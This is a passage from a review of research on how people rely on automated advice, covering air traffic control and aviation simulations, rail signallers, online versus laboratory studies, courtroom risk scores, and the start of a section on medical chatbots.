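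Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, used a task of the simpler kind. It is still an advice task, but it shows in detail how a recommendation changes a decision. Each trial ran as follows:

1. Two aircraft appear at the same altitude, on paths that cross at right angles.
2. Labels beside them give their speeds, and the aid's advice appears underneath ("conflict" or "non-conflict"). In blocks without the aid, a meaningless row of symbols takes its place.
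3. The participant has eight seconds to judge whether the aircraft will come within five nautical miles of each other.
4. If she is wrong or too slow, a message gives the correct answer.

The 24 participants were psychology students and members of a university's community research pool. Each made 2,400 decisions in the laboratory over two sessions of about 90 minutes. They had the aid for half of the decisions, and it was right 90 per cent of the time.

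| | With the aid | Matched trials without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% |
| Time to a correct answer when the aid was right | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Time to a correct answer when the aid was wrong | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

By the simple measure, overreliance was 27 per cent, but participants got 11 per cent of the matched trials wrong without any advice. The aid's errors therefore account for about 16 of the 27 percentage points. Overall, the aid still raised accuracy from 89 to about 92 per cent.

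The response times give a clue to how people used the advice. Strickland and colleagues modelled each decision as a race between two counters, one for "conflict" and one for "non-conflict". Each counter starts at a random level and rises at a steady rate, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer:

decision time = (threshold − starting level) ÷ rate

Suppose both counters have 80 units to climb. The counter for the right answer rises by 40 units a second and would finish in 2 seconds, while the counter for the wrong answer rises by 25 and would need 3.2. Wrong advice could speed up the wrong counter. At 45 units a second it would win after 1.8 seconds, and the participant would make a fast mistake. Wrong advice could also slow the right counter. At 32 units a second it would still win, but only after 2.5 seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

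The results mostly fit the second account. Participants who resisted wrong advice took almost half a second longer, and right advice did not make them faster. The fitted model included both effects, but the slowing was much larger. Advice that only slows one answer can't produce a decision by itself, so participants must also have been looking at the aircraft.

They had good reason to look, because accepting wrong advice reduced their bonus nine times as much as other mistakes did. They didn't know the exact penalty, but the instructions warned them that it was larger. People may also respond differently to a more reliable aid. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) compared aids that were right 75 and 95 per cent of the time. Participants treated the weaker aid mainly as an adviser, but the stronger one pushed them directly towards its answer. If this pattern continues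 at higher reliability, experiments with mediocre aids will underestimate how much people depend on very good ones.

### Ninety minutes of simulated traffic

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied supervision in *Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In their laboratory, 204 students at the University of Western Australia worked through three half-hour scenarios on a two-monitor simulator. The airspace usually held about eight aircraft. Students accepted each one as it arrived and handed it off as it left, while watching for conflicts.

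For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the others, it highlighted all pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which would come too close. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts. Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve one it missed, although they caught about as many as the other students. They also trusted the automation more.

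In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) found that people who were better at spotting conflicts manually were faster and more accurate when the automation failed. Professional controllers should therefore have an advantage, but much of the variation between people was unrelated to this skill, so being good at the manual task doesn't guarantee good supervision.

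Automation that misses one conflict in five fails often. If a real system missed one in 1,000, a supervisor would meet one failure every 50 hours at the simulator's rate of 20 conflicts an hour. The 102 students with the more powerful automation faced 612 failures in 153 hours of supervision. Observing as many failures at a rate of one in 1,000 would have taken 30,600 hours. The researchers could instead give each person a single failure late in the session, but would then need many more people.

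Frequent failures also change what participants expect. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates followed the aid's true reliability with a delay and were strongly affected by the latest outcome. A student who has just noticed the aid miss a conflict is therefore probably more alert to the next miss than an operator who last saw a failure months ago.

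### Laboratory findings that did not replicate

Supervision research gives reasons to be cautious about treating laboratory results as the standard for online studies, as comparisons of the two often do. Griffiths and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment partly to repeat one of their earlier experiments, in which 102 students used the more powerful automation. Those students responded more slowly to failures after their trust had risen above its usual level, especially if they were trusting to begin with. Students who were generally less tired than others responded faster when their fatigue increased.

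Neither result appeared among the 102 new students who used the same automation. They were from the same university as the earlier students and similar in age and gender, but they had done an extra hour of conflict detection beforehand and reported more fatigue and workload. These differences may have contributed to the failure to replicate, although overall performance was much the same in both studies. The slower response with more powerful automation did agree with previous research. That result is a simple difference between two randomly assigned groups, whereas the results that failed to replicate depended on how changes in a person's mood combined with their usual mood.

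A better-known finding about trust has also failed to replicate. In a 1996 study, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had engineering students run a simulated plant that pasteurized milk. The students could control it manually or automatically, and the equipment sometimes malfunctioned. Muir and Moray wanted to know which beliefs trust depends on as people gain experience:

- Predictability: the operator can tell what the machine will do.
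- Dependability: she can count on it to do its job.
- Faith: she believes it will cope with situations she has not yet seen.

They expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, as people relied less on observation. Instead, faith was the best predictor of trust at the start, followed by dependability and finally predictability. Other researchers widely cited this as evidence that people begin with a leap of faith.

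*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) followed the original 1996 procedure with undergraduates. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Participants also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike those in the 1996 study. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reprogrammed the simulation and ran two experiments, the second with engineering students to match the original sample. In both experiments, dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later.

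The participants' field of study therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. People may have changed since 1996, as today's students have used automated devices all their lives. The original ranking may also have been due to chance. Someone who calls a machine dependable will usually call it predictable too, and when ratings overlap this much, small differences between samples can change which rating predicts trust best. The new ranking may be due to chance for the same reason, though three experiments found that faith does not come first.

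Such checks are uncommon. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) looked for replications among 550 studies in *Human Factors*, a leading journal for this research, and reported a rate of 8.59 per cent. When an online study contradicts a laboratory finding, that finding may therefore never have been repeated in a laboratory either.

### Pilots and controllers make similar errors

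Two studies from the 1990s allow a rough comparison of students and professionals. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simplified flight task with gauges to watch. Some had an aid that reported important events. When the aid failed to report an event, these students noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted those instructions.

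In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated cockpit. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation's failures. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning that the other instruments did not support, and many later remembered seeing confirming evidence that had never appeared. The tasks were too different to compare the error rates closely, but experience did not prevent the pilots from missing failures or acting on a false warning.

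Students and pilots did differ in how they responded to accountability. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their performance. Telling pilots the same thing made no clear difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. With 25 pilots, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Professionals may also already have a sense of responsibility that an experimenter's instructions can't change much. In that case, an experiment with students would show the problem correctly but exaggerate how much such instructions help professionals.

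*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005) reports a similar harm from failed automation among experienced controllers. An aid that warned of conflicts improved their performance when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. The results from the students in Perth and from the controllers both support the conclusion that good automation can make its own failures harder to catch.

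### How professionals divide the work

In most of these experiments, participants had little control over what the automation did. Professionals often decide which parts of the job to give to the automation, and these choices are also a form of reliance.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes, each aviator tracked a target, managed resources, monitored gauges and handled radio messages at the same time. They could automate any of the four tasks when they wished, and the system suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

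The aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and the gauges in 24. The first two tasks need constant adjustment, so automating them frees more attention. The aviators scored higher when they used more automation, but did not report a lower workload. They were more likely to accept the system's suggestions when their workload was high.

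The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation. This is only weak evidence that trust is irrelevant, because with 17 people a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The correlation between stated and actual reliance in the language-model study described earlier was weaker than that, so it would not have been significant in a sample this small. The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, but five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference.

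De Rooij worked with professional controllers from Maastricht, who handle high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and part of Germany. In his first simulator experiment, they chose which flights to give to the automation and mostly ignored the system's suggestions. Most also rejected the idea of giving the automation one area of the sky and keeping another for themselves. They preferred to divide flights by how they might interact with other traffic. In a later, more realistic experiment, controllers again preferred this approach to a simpler division by traffic flow, and it was slightly more efficient.

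The controllers were willing to use automation but objected to how the system divided the flights. An observer who only counted ignored suggestions would have recorded this as underreliance. A novice would have had little basis for objecting.

Rail signallers also use automation selectively. Researchers observed 21 signallers in four British control centres. Each signaller had at least five years' experience of software that sets routes for trains. The signallers could switch it off, block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it did. During 90-minute observations, they spent an average of 48 per cent of their time monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. Only one chose not to use the software. They all agreed that it worked well in normal conditions but had little confidence in it during disruption.

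Signallers who intervened less often were more likely to say they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. Their views of its competence did not clearly differ from those of signallers who intervened more. This seems to conflict with laboratory research, which finds that reliability and competence matter most. The researchers suggested that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory.

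The evidence also fits a weaker conclusion. Laboratory researchers give different groups automation of different quality, so the effect of quality is easy to see. The signallers all used the same system, so its actual quality could explain little of the difference between them. The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers ran 57 tests, comparing groups of between five and eight people on 19 statements for each of three activities. About three tests would be expected to give significant results by chance, and nine did. The study is good evidence that understanding deserves attention, but not that reliability stops mattering at work.

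Samples of professionals are small throughout this research. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* studied nine trainee controllers. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* recorded the brain activity of 14 professionals in a realistic simulation. Groups this small can show how experts work but are poorly suited to detecting modest differences between types of automation. Larger studies of novices can detect such differences, if the novices' task is close enough to the real job.

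### Moving a long watch into a browser

The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues took nearly four hours, including the extra task and breaks. Students had 25 minutes of instruction and 30 minutes of manual practice before they learned to use the automation. An online study of that length would be expensive, and many people would probably drop out. Those who stayed might be unusually patient, which matters in a study of attention. Researchers could spread the training over several days, but they would lose more participants between sessions.

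Shorter simulations do work online. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from collisions on their own computers. The session lasted about 45 minutes and had 40 encounters. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid recommended an action, and the student had eight seconds to act. The aid recommended the wrong direction in four of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

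Students followed the aid more often than in an earlier experiment, where the rate was 71 per cent. The aid's advice now took account of navigation rules as well as safety and efficiency, and the instructions explained this. Trust and behaviour were again only weakly related. The experiment shows that a browser can run a moving simulation with realistic rules. But the aid prompted students on every encounter, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice a failure during a long quiet period. The participants were students earning course credit, not crowd workers.

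Several experiments have compared basic attention tasks online and in the laboratory, but few studies have done this for supervising automation. Luna, Roca and colleagues (2020) noted in *Measuring attention and vigilance in the laboratory vs. online* that even online tests of attention were rare. The existing results are fairly encouraging. In *Doing Experimental Psychological Research from Remote*, Del Popolo Cristaldi, Granziol and colleagues (2022) reproduced all the main effects of a laboratory alertness task online, with people aged 19 to 69. In *The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance*, Mechanical Turk workers responded about 25 milliseconds more slowly than laboratory participants, but were just as good at not pressing a key when they were supposed to hold back.

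Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, is closer to what supervisors need. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, gave 130 people in a laboratory a vigilance task that other researchers had developed online. They reproduced the online result on some performance measures but not others. Even a full match would not show how people behave when automation does most of the watching.

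The number of tasks people have also affects how well they detect automation failures. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people became poor at detecting failures of consistently reliable automation after about 20 minutes when they had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well. An online experiment that simplifies the job to one task could therefore remove the problem it is meant to study.

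Crowd workers can handle two tasks at once. *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices* used a dual task on Mechanical Turk and in a laboratory, and performance varied between people to a similar degree in both. The online sessions averaged about 12 minutes and the laboratory session about 16, so the workers probably weren't taking long breaks to do other things, though staying focused for 12 minutes is much easier than staying focused for a shift.

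Online participants also do other things during a study. *A desire for distraction* combined 16 online studies with nearly 3,000 participants and found that an average of 38 per cent used other media while taking part, with rates ranging from 9 to 85 per cent. A participant watching a video may miss an automation failure that she would have noticed in a laboratory.

Removing all distractions would not make the task realistic either. The rail signallers spent an average of 22 per cent of their time on unrelated activities such as talking to colleagues or reading a newspaper. But they kept returning to their screens, and none was away from the workstation for more than three minutes at a time. They knew when traffic was likely to need attention, and monitored more actively around the times they intervened. A crowd participant watching a video in another tab lacks the experience to judge when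 the task is likely to need attention, and has no colleague nearby.

A comparison group without automation would help researchers separate ordinary distraction from overreliance, because distracted people would miss events in both groups. It would not separate the two completely, since automation gives participants more time to open another tab and could therefore increase distraction more online than in a control room. Researchers could record when the simulation is no longer the active window, though this would not detect a phone or a television. Before recruiting a crowd sample, they could also run the same 90-minute simulation with students at home and in the laboratory to see how much the setting matters.

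## Crime risk scores: crowd participants in place of judges

Few studies of supervision compare crowd participants with professionals at work. Research on how people respond to crime risk scores allows a closer comparison, because it includes online experiments, studies of court records and a randomised trial with a working judge. The scores estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and many US judges see one when they set bail or pass sentence.

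### Untrained people against a commercial tool

A 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid cast doubt on the value of the scores. They recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences as an adult and as a juvenile. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool.

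Participants did not see COMPAS's predictions, so the experiment did not measure reliance. But its results affect what counts as appropriate reliance. If people with no legal training predict as well as the tool, a judge who ignores it loses little accuracy.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the design had made prediction easier than it is in court. Participants saw only a few facts, most of them informative, and were told after every answer whether they were right. Close to half of the defendants were arrested again, so participants did not have to adjust for a rare outcome. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. Some participants got no feedback, and some predicted arrests for violent crimes, which were much rarer. In two other sets of cases, some participants read longer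 descriptions with ten more risk factors, such as employment and substance use.

The table shows how often participants and COMPAS were right about the Florida defendants. For participants who received feedback, it covers only the last 10 of their 50 answers, after they had time to learn.

| | Participants with feedback | Participants without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 64% | 62% | 65% |
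| New arrest for a violent crime (11% of defendants) | 83% | 60% | 89% |

The first row reproduces the 2018 result. In the second, participants without feedback greatly overestimated the risk, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these arrests were. Feedback corrected much of the error. But predicting that no defendant would have a new violent arrest would also have been right 89 per cent of the time, so COMPAS's accuracy in this row is not evidence that it can distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

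Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and tools ranked offenders by risk. With short descriptions, participants ranked them roughly as well as the tools did. Longer descriptions improved a statistical model's rankings but not the participants'. In one set of cases, 9 per cent of offenders went back to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected in a random half. The riskiest half included 74 per cent when ranked by the existing tool and 80 per cent when ranked by the researchers' own model.

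The 2018 result therefore seems sound for the conditions Dressel and Farid tested, but courts are more like the conditions in which algorithms did better. A judge has far more than five facts to consider and may never learn what a defendant did after release. Even the longer descriptions, unlike a court file, contained only facts relevant to the risk.

### Forty offenders at about ten seconds each

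Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, did measure reliance. They built a risk tool from the records of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42 per cent of whom had a new arrest within three years. The tool was right about 66 per cent of the time, which is similar to tools that courts use. Participants on Mechanical Turk then judged 40 of these offenders from short descriptions. For each one, they estimated the probability of a new arrest on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and separately answered yes or no to whether there had been one. The experiment had three parts:

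1. For 14 offenders, participants answered without the tool and then learned what had happened.
2. For the next 25, they saw the tool's estimate but not the outcome. About half of the participants saw the estimate together with the description. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise both answers.
3. For the last offender, everyone saw the estimate together with the description.

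Participants earned $1.50 plus up to $5 for accuracy. Three of the descriptions were attention checks that stated the right answer in the text, and anyone who got one wrong had to stop. Of the 1,438 people who tried the survey, about 900 failed a check, and the final sample was 531.

Some inattentive people probably passed the checks. Each check had two possible answers, so a person who never read the descriptions had a one in eight chance of passing all three. If everyone who failed was guessing, about 130 guessers would have passed by luck, almost a quarter of the final sample. The true number is probably lower, since some who failed may have been careful people who made one mistake.

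The time participants took also suggests that many read quickly or not at all. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each assessment, and the median was 10. These figures include the second answers of people who were revising, which took less time, but without them the median was still only 12 seconds to read a paragraph and answer two questions. Many assessments took less than five seconds.

Researchers usually report how long the whole survey took, which hides how participants spent that time. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 47 minutes between accepting the task and submitting it, but participants spent only 28 minutes on the survey. They also took breaks. On average, a single offender accounted for about 12 per cent of a participant's time across the 40 cases, compared with 2.5 per cent if the time had been divided equally.

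Accuracy is also a poor measure of effort, because even careful people often fail to predict a new arrest. Participants who took longer were slightly more accurate, mainly because a few people who rushed did very badly. Fogliato and colleagues repeated their analyses without the fastest answers, and their main conclusions held.

### Answers that did not follow from the stated probabilities

The payment scheme gave participants a reason to answer yes whenever they thought a new arrest was more likely than not, and no otherwise. Only about a third always did so. When participants put the probability below 50 per cent, they still predicted a new arrest in 26 per cent of cases. Most participants did not follow a different fixed cut-off either.

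Some participants may have struggled with probabilities or answered carelessly. Others may have considered it worse to miss a future offender than to accuse someone wrongly, although both mistakes affected their pay equally. A judge who detains someone with a 30 per cent risk of offending may be reasoning the same way, but she would not be making a mistake if she considers the potential harm serious enough.

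The mismatch affects other studies, including Lin and colleagues' study, which asked only for probabilities and counted anything above 50 per cent as a prediction of a new arrest. When Fogliato and colleagues converted their own participants' estimates in this way, the converted answers wrongly predicted a new arrest for 41 per cent of offenders who were not rearrested, compared with 49 per cent for the participants' actual yes-or-no answers. Asking for yes-or-no answers would therefore probably have lowered people's measured accuracy even further where new arrests were rare, so the finding that algorithms did better in those cases should still hold.

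The type of question also changed how much participants seemed to rely on the tool. Those who answered before seeing its estimate then moved their probabilities 37 per cent of the way towards it on average, a weight of advice of 0.37. They changed their yes-or-no answers in only 10 per cent of cases, and almost a third of these changes were away from the tool's prediction. When their first answer disagreed with the prediction, they switched to match it about 18 per cent of the time. One reason for the difference between the two measures may be that participants saw only a percentage from the tool, which the researchers converted into a yes or no for the analysis.

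Participants said they had revised 34 per cent of their yes-or-no answers after seeing the tool's estimate, more than three times the share they actually revised.

### No anchoring and no racial difference in influence

Participants who saw the tool's estimate from the start ended up further from it than those who answered before seeing it and then revised. The first group's estimates were 16.1 percentage points away from the tool's on average, while the second group's began 18.8 points away and finished 13.3 points away. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, should have had the opposite effect. Yes-or-no answers matched the tool's prediction equally often in both groups, and accuracy was about the same.

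Answering first was one of the steps that reduced overreliance in the earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given an opinion felt free to accept the tool's, while the others wanted to show that they were not just copying. Being asked the same question twice may also have made participants think they should change something. Researchers can't assume that answering first always makes people rely less on advice.

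In two studies published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that showing participants a risk score raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for White ones. If judges responded in the same way, a score could increase racial disparities even if the score itself were fair. Fogliato and colleagues also failed to reproduce this result. They found that the tool had about the same influence on estimates for both groups, but they counted a difference as significant only if the p-value was below 0.001, so they could have missed a modest one.

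Despite the tool's equal influence, participants' errors differed by race. Among offenders who were not arrested again, participants using the tool wrongly predicted a new arrest for 61 per cent of Black offenders and 47 per cent of White offenders. The tool alone did so for about 35 and 13 per cent. Part of the racial gap reflects the higher rate of new arrests among Black offenders in the data, and arrests depend on policing as well as on crime.

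### A prediction is not a sentence

Fogliato and colleagues also compared participants' predictions with the judges' sentences in the Pennsylvania records. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines depend mainly on the person's criminal record and the gravity of the offence, which the state scores on a scale. Each one-step increase in gravity was associated with 63 per cent higher odds that the judge would send the offender to jail or prison, but only 5 per cent higher odds that a participant would predict a new arrest.

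Drug cases show the difference most clearly:

| | Felony drug charge | Misdemeanour drug charge |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 47% | 45% |
| Participants predicted a new arrest | 66% | 59% |
| Judge ordered jail or prison | 68% | 21% |

The risk of a new arrest was nearly the same for both charges, but judges were more than three times as likely to lock up people with the more serious one. Even if a risk score had changed judges' estimates of these offenders' risk, it might have had little effect on the sentences. Participants who predict arrests are therefore doing something similar to the proxy task in the nutrition experiment. Their answers show how a score affects beliefs about risk, but not whether those beliefs change decisions.

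### Lurie and Mulligan's objection

Lurie and Mulligan (2020), in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, argue that researchers should reconsider using crowd experiments to assess the effects of risk scores on courts. Their first concern is ecological validity, because judges' legal training, professional identity and colleagues affect how they use a tool. They cite interviews and observations by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found judges resisting risk tools because the tools were opaque and commercial and did not capture professional judgement.

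Their second concern is that the experiments treat accurate prediction as the purpose of a judge's work. A judge who departs from a score may be pursuing justice in a way the score leaves out. Their third concern is ethical. Crowd studies are quick and cheap, but policymakers may act on them, and the consequences fall on defendants, disproportionately people of colour. Lurie and Mulligan compare this with drug trials that recruited only men because testing women was more complicated.

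To support the first point, they cite *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts* (1975). Ebbesen and Konecni gave 18 judges in San Diego eight invented robbery cases each and asked how much bail they would set. Bail is money that a defendant pays to go free until trial. Observers then sat in court and recorded 106 real bail decisions by five of the same judges.

| Information | Effect in the invented cases | Effect in court |
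|---|---|---|
| Defendant's ties to the area | Largest | None beyond the lawyers' recommendations |
| Prosecutor's recommendation | Second largest | By far the largest |
| Criminal record | Third largest | None beyond the lawyers' recommendations |
| Defence lawyer's recommendation | None detected | Some |
| Severity of the crime | Not tested, as all were robberies | Mostly through the lawyers' recommendations |

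When they decided cases on paper, the judges seemed to consider whether a defendant had reasons to stay in town, but in court they mostly followed the prosecutor. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* reports a similar pattern in two other courts. Its simple model, in which judges rely on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and other judges, predicted bail decisions better than a model in which judges weigh each case carefully.

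The 1975 study is limited because its courtroom data are correlational, and prosecutors may already have taken some of the facts into account. The judges also knew that a student was surveying them and may have wanted to appear impartial. But if the result is right, it is a stronger argument against written cases than against crowd participants. The judges were the same in both settings, so replacing crowd workers with judges would not have solved the problem. The result also suggests that a vignette with a score but no prosecutor may exaggerate the score's influence, because judges in court also receive the prosecutor's recommendation, which they already tend to follow.

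Asking judges how they decide is not a reliable alternative. *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1985) reports that a wide range of evidence suggests decision makers in criminal justice follow different policies from the ones they believe they follow.

Fogliato and colleagues accept much of the objection but argue that crowd studies can still reveal general features of how people make decisions with an algorithm. They would not be surprised if judges who took their survey gave similar predictions, and are more concerned that predictions are not decisions. Their argument is a reasonable defence of some findings, such as the gap between probabilities and yes-or-no answers, which gives any researcher a reason to choose the question carefully, whoever the participants are. The argument does not justify using crowd results to estimate how many more people a court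 would detain after adopting a score.

### How judges used scores in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied what happened when judges in Virginia began to see risk scores at sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response but often departed from the recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

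An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), explains how the system worked. From 2002, the state recommended an alternative to jail or prison, or a shorter term, for nonviolent offenders whose score fell below a cut-off. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Still, judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

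Judges resisted the tool partly because of how it scored young defendants. It gave them high scores because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by 4 points. An experiment that scored judges on predicting new arrests would count this leniency as underreliance, although the judges may have agreed with the tool about the risk and also considered other things.

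Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the scores increased racial disparities across the state, but disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Judges there were more likely to be lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Green and Chen raised a similar concern, so the failure to reproduce their result with crowd participants is not a good reason to dismiss the concern for courts.

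Lawyers negotiate many of these sentences in plea deals, which the judge then approves. The study therefore measures how the whole court responded, including prosecutors who saw the score before the judge did. No experiment with individual participants reproduces this court-wide response.

### When judges overrule a score at bail hearings

Bail is closer to a pure prediction task, because in some places judges may by law consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied one such place, a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it.

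It is hard to tell whether the overrides were wise, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would detain, so the researchers used the lenient judges' cases to help estimate the missing outcomes. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a judge could appear to make better predictions just by detaining more people.

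When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

Most judges, like most crowd participants, would have predicted better by following the algorithm more often. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 57.5 per cent of the time even with the tool's help, while the tool was right 66.3 per cent of the time. This agreement between judges and crowd participants is some of the best support for the claim that crowd studies can reveal general patterns.

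The successful minority of judges is harder to reproduce with a vignette, because they seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In the Pennsylvania experiment, 31 per cent of participants were more accurate than the tool, but each saw only 25 cases, so many could have done this by luck. Everything in the descriptions was also available to the tool, so the experiment removed the main advantage that a good judge has over an algorithm.

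### A randomised trial with one judge

Court records can show what happened after a risk score was introduced, but other things may have changed at the same time. Imai, Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate a person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. Court staff calculated it for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers.

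The draft covers about 1,890 people arrested in the first year of the trial. The judge released 74.4 per cent of them without cash bail when the score was available and 74.8 per cent when it was not. There were hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but little sign that it changed existing racial bias.

The judge may have used the score even if its average effect was small. In Virginia, the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders also stayed the same, because longer sentences for some people offset shorter ones for others. Like online experiments that don't ask for an answer before showing the advice, the trial can't show how often the score changed individual decisions. Researchers can collect that first answer much more easily online than in a busy court.

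Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question the trial analysis's assumption that showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in others. A single judge handled all the cases and saw scores for only half of them. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might give the score little weight because it is often missing, but rely on it much more if it came with every case.

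Raji and Liu describe this possibility with a simple model:

chance of following the score = baseline + sensitivity × share of earlier cases with a score

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and the sensitivity is 0.6. In 10 of every 100 cases, the score favours detaining someone whom the judge would otherwise release, and it never favours the reverse. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Score in half of the cases | Score in every case |
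|---|---|---|
| Chance of following it after a disagreement | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Extra detentions per 100 cases with a score | 5 | 8 |

A trial like the one in Dane County would show an effect of 5 percentage points, but adopting the score for every case would have an effect of 8.

A trial could also overestimate the effect. If a judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, she may respond to most of them during a trial but ignore more of them once every case has a score. In a third model, judges follow the score less as they see it make more mistakes. This would require them to learn the outcomes, which they often do not.

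Imai and colleagues tested whether scores in some cases affected decisions in others and found no significant evidence that they did. According to Raji and Liu, the test could not have detected this kind of influence, because in their model it depends on the share of cases with a score. The test rearranges which cases had a score but keeps that share at one half.

Raji and Liu simulated different ways of dividing the Dane County cases between judges. The estimated effect of the score changed by up to ten times for non-White women and hardly at all for White men. The simulated judges followed the models by design, so these results show only how large the problem could be. Non-White women also accounted for only 154 of the cases.

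One remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some see scores in every case and others in none. This would take many judges, because with only two, a difference in their decisions could reflect how strict each one is, and Angelova and colleagues found that judges vary widely. Few courts have enough judges for such a trial, but online researchers can recruit hundreds of participants and show them scores in a tenth, half or all of their cases. Such an experiment could test whether people respond to partial exposure at all, but not how strongly judges respond to it.

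## Medical advice: members of the public and clinicians as participants

Crowd participants who predict arrests differ from judges in both who they are and the task they perform, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more. Medical studies make the two easier to separate. Members of the public do ask chatbots about their symptoms, so an online sample can consist of the right people even when the symptoms are invented. Other experiments have recruited clinicians for tasks that barely resemble their work.

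### Asking a chatbot about imagined symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,298 UK adults whose mix of backgrounds was similar to the national population's, and paid each £2.25.

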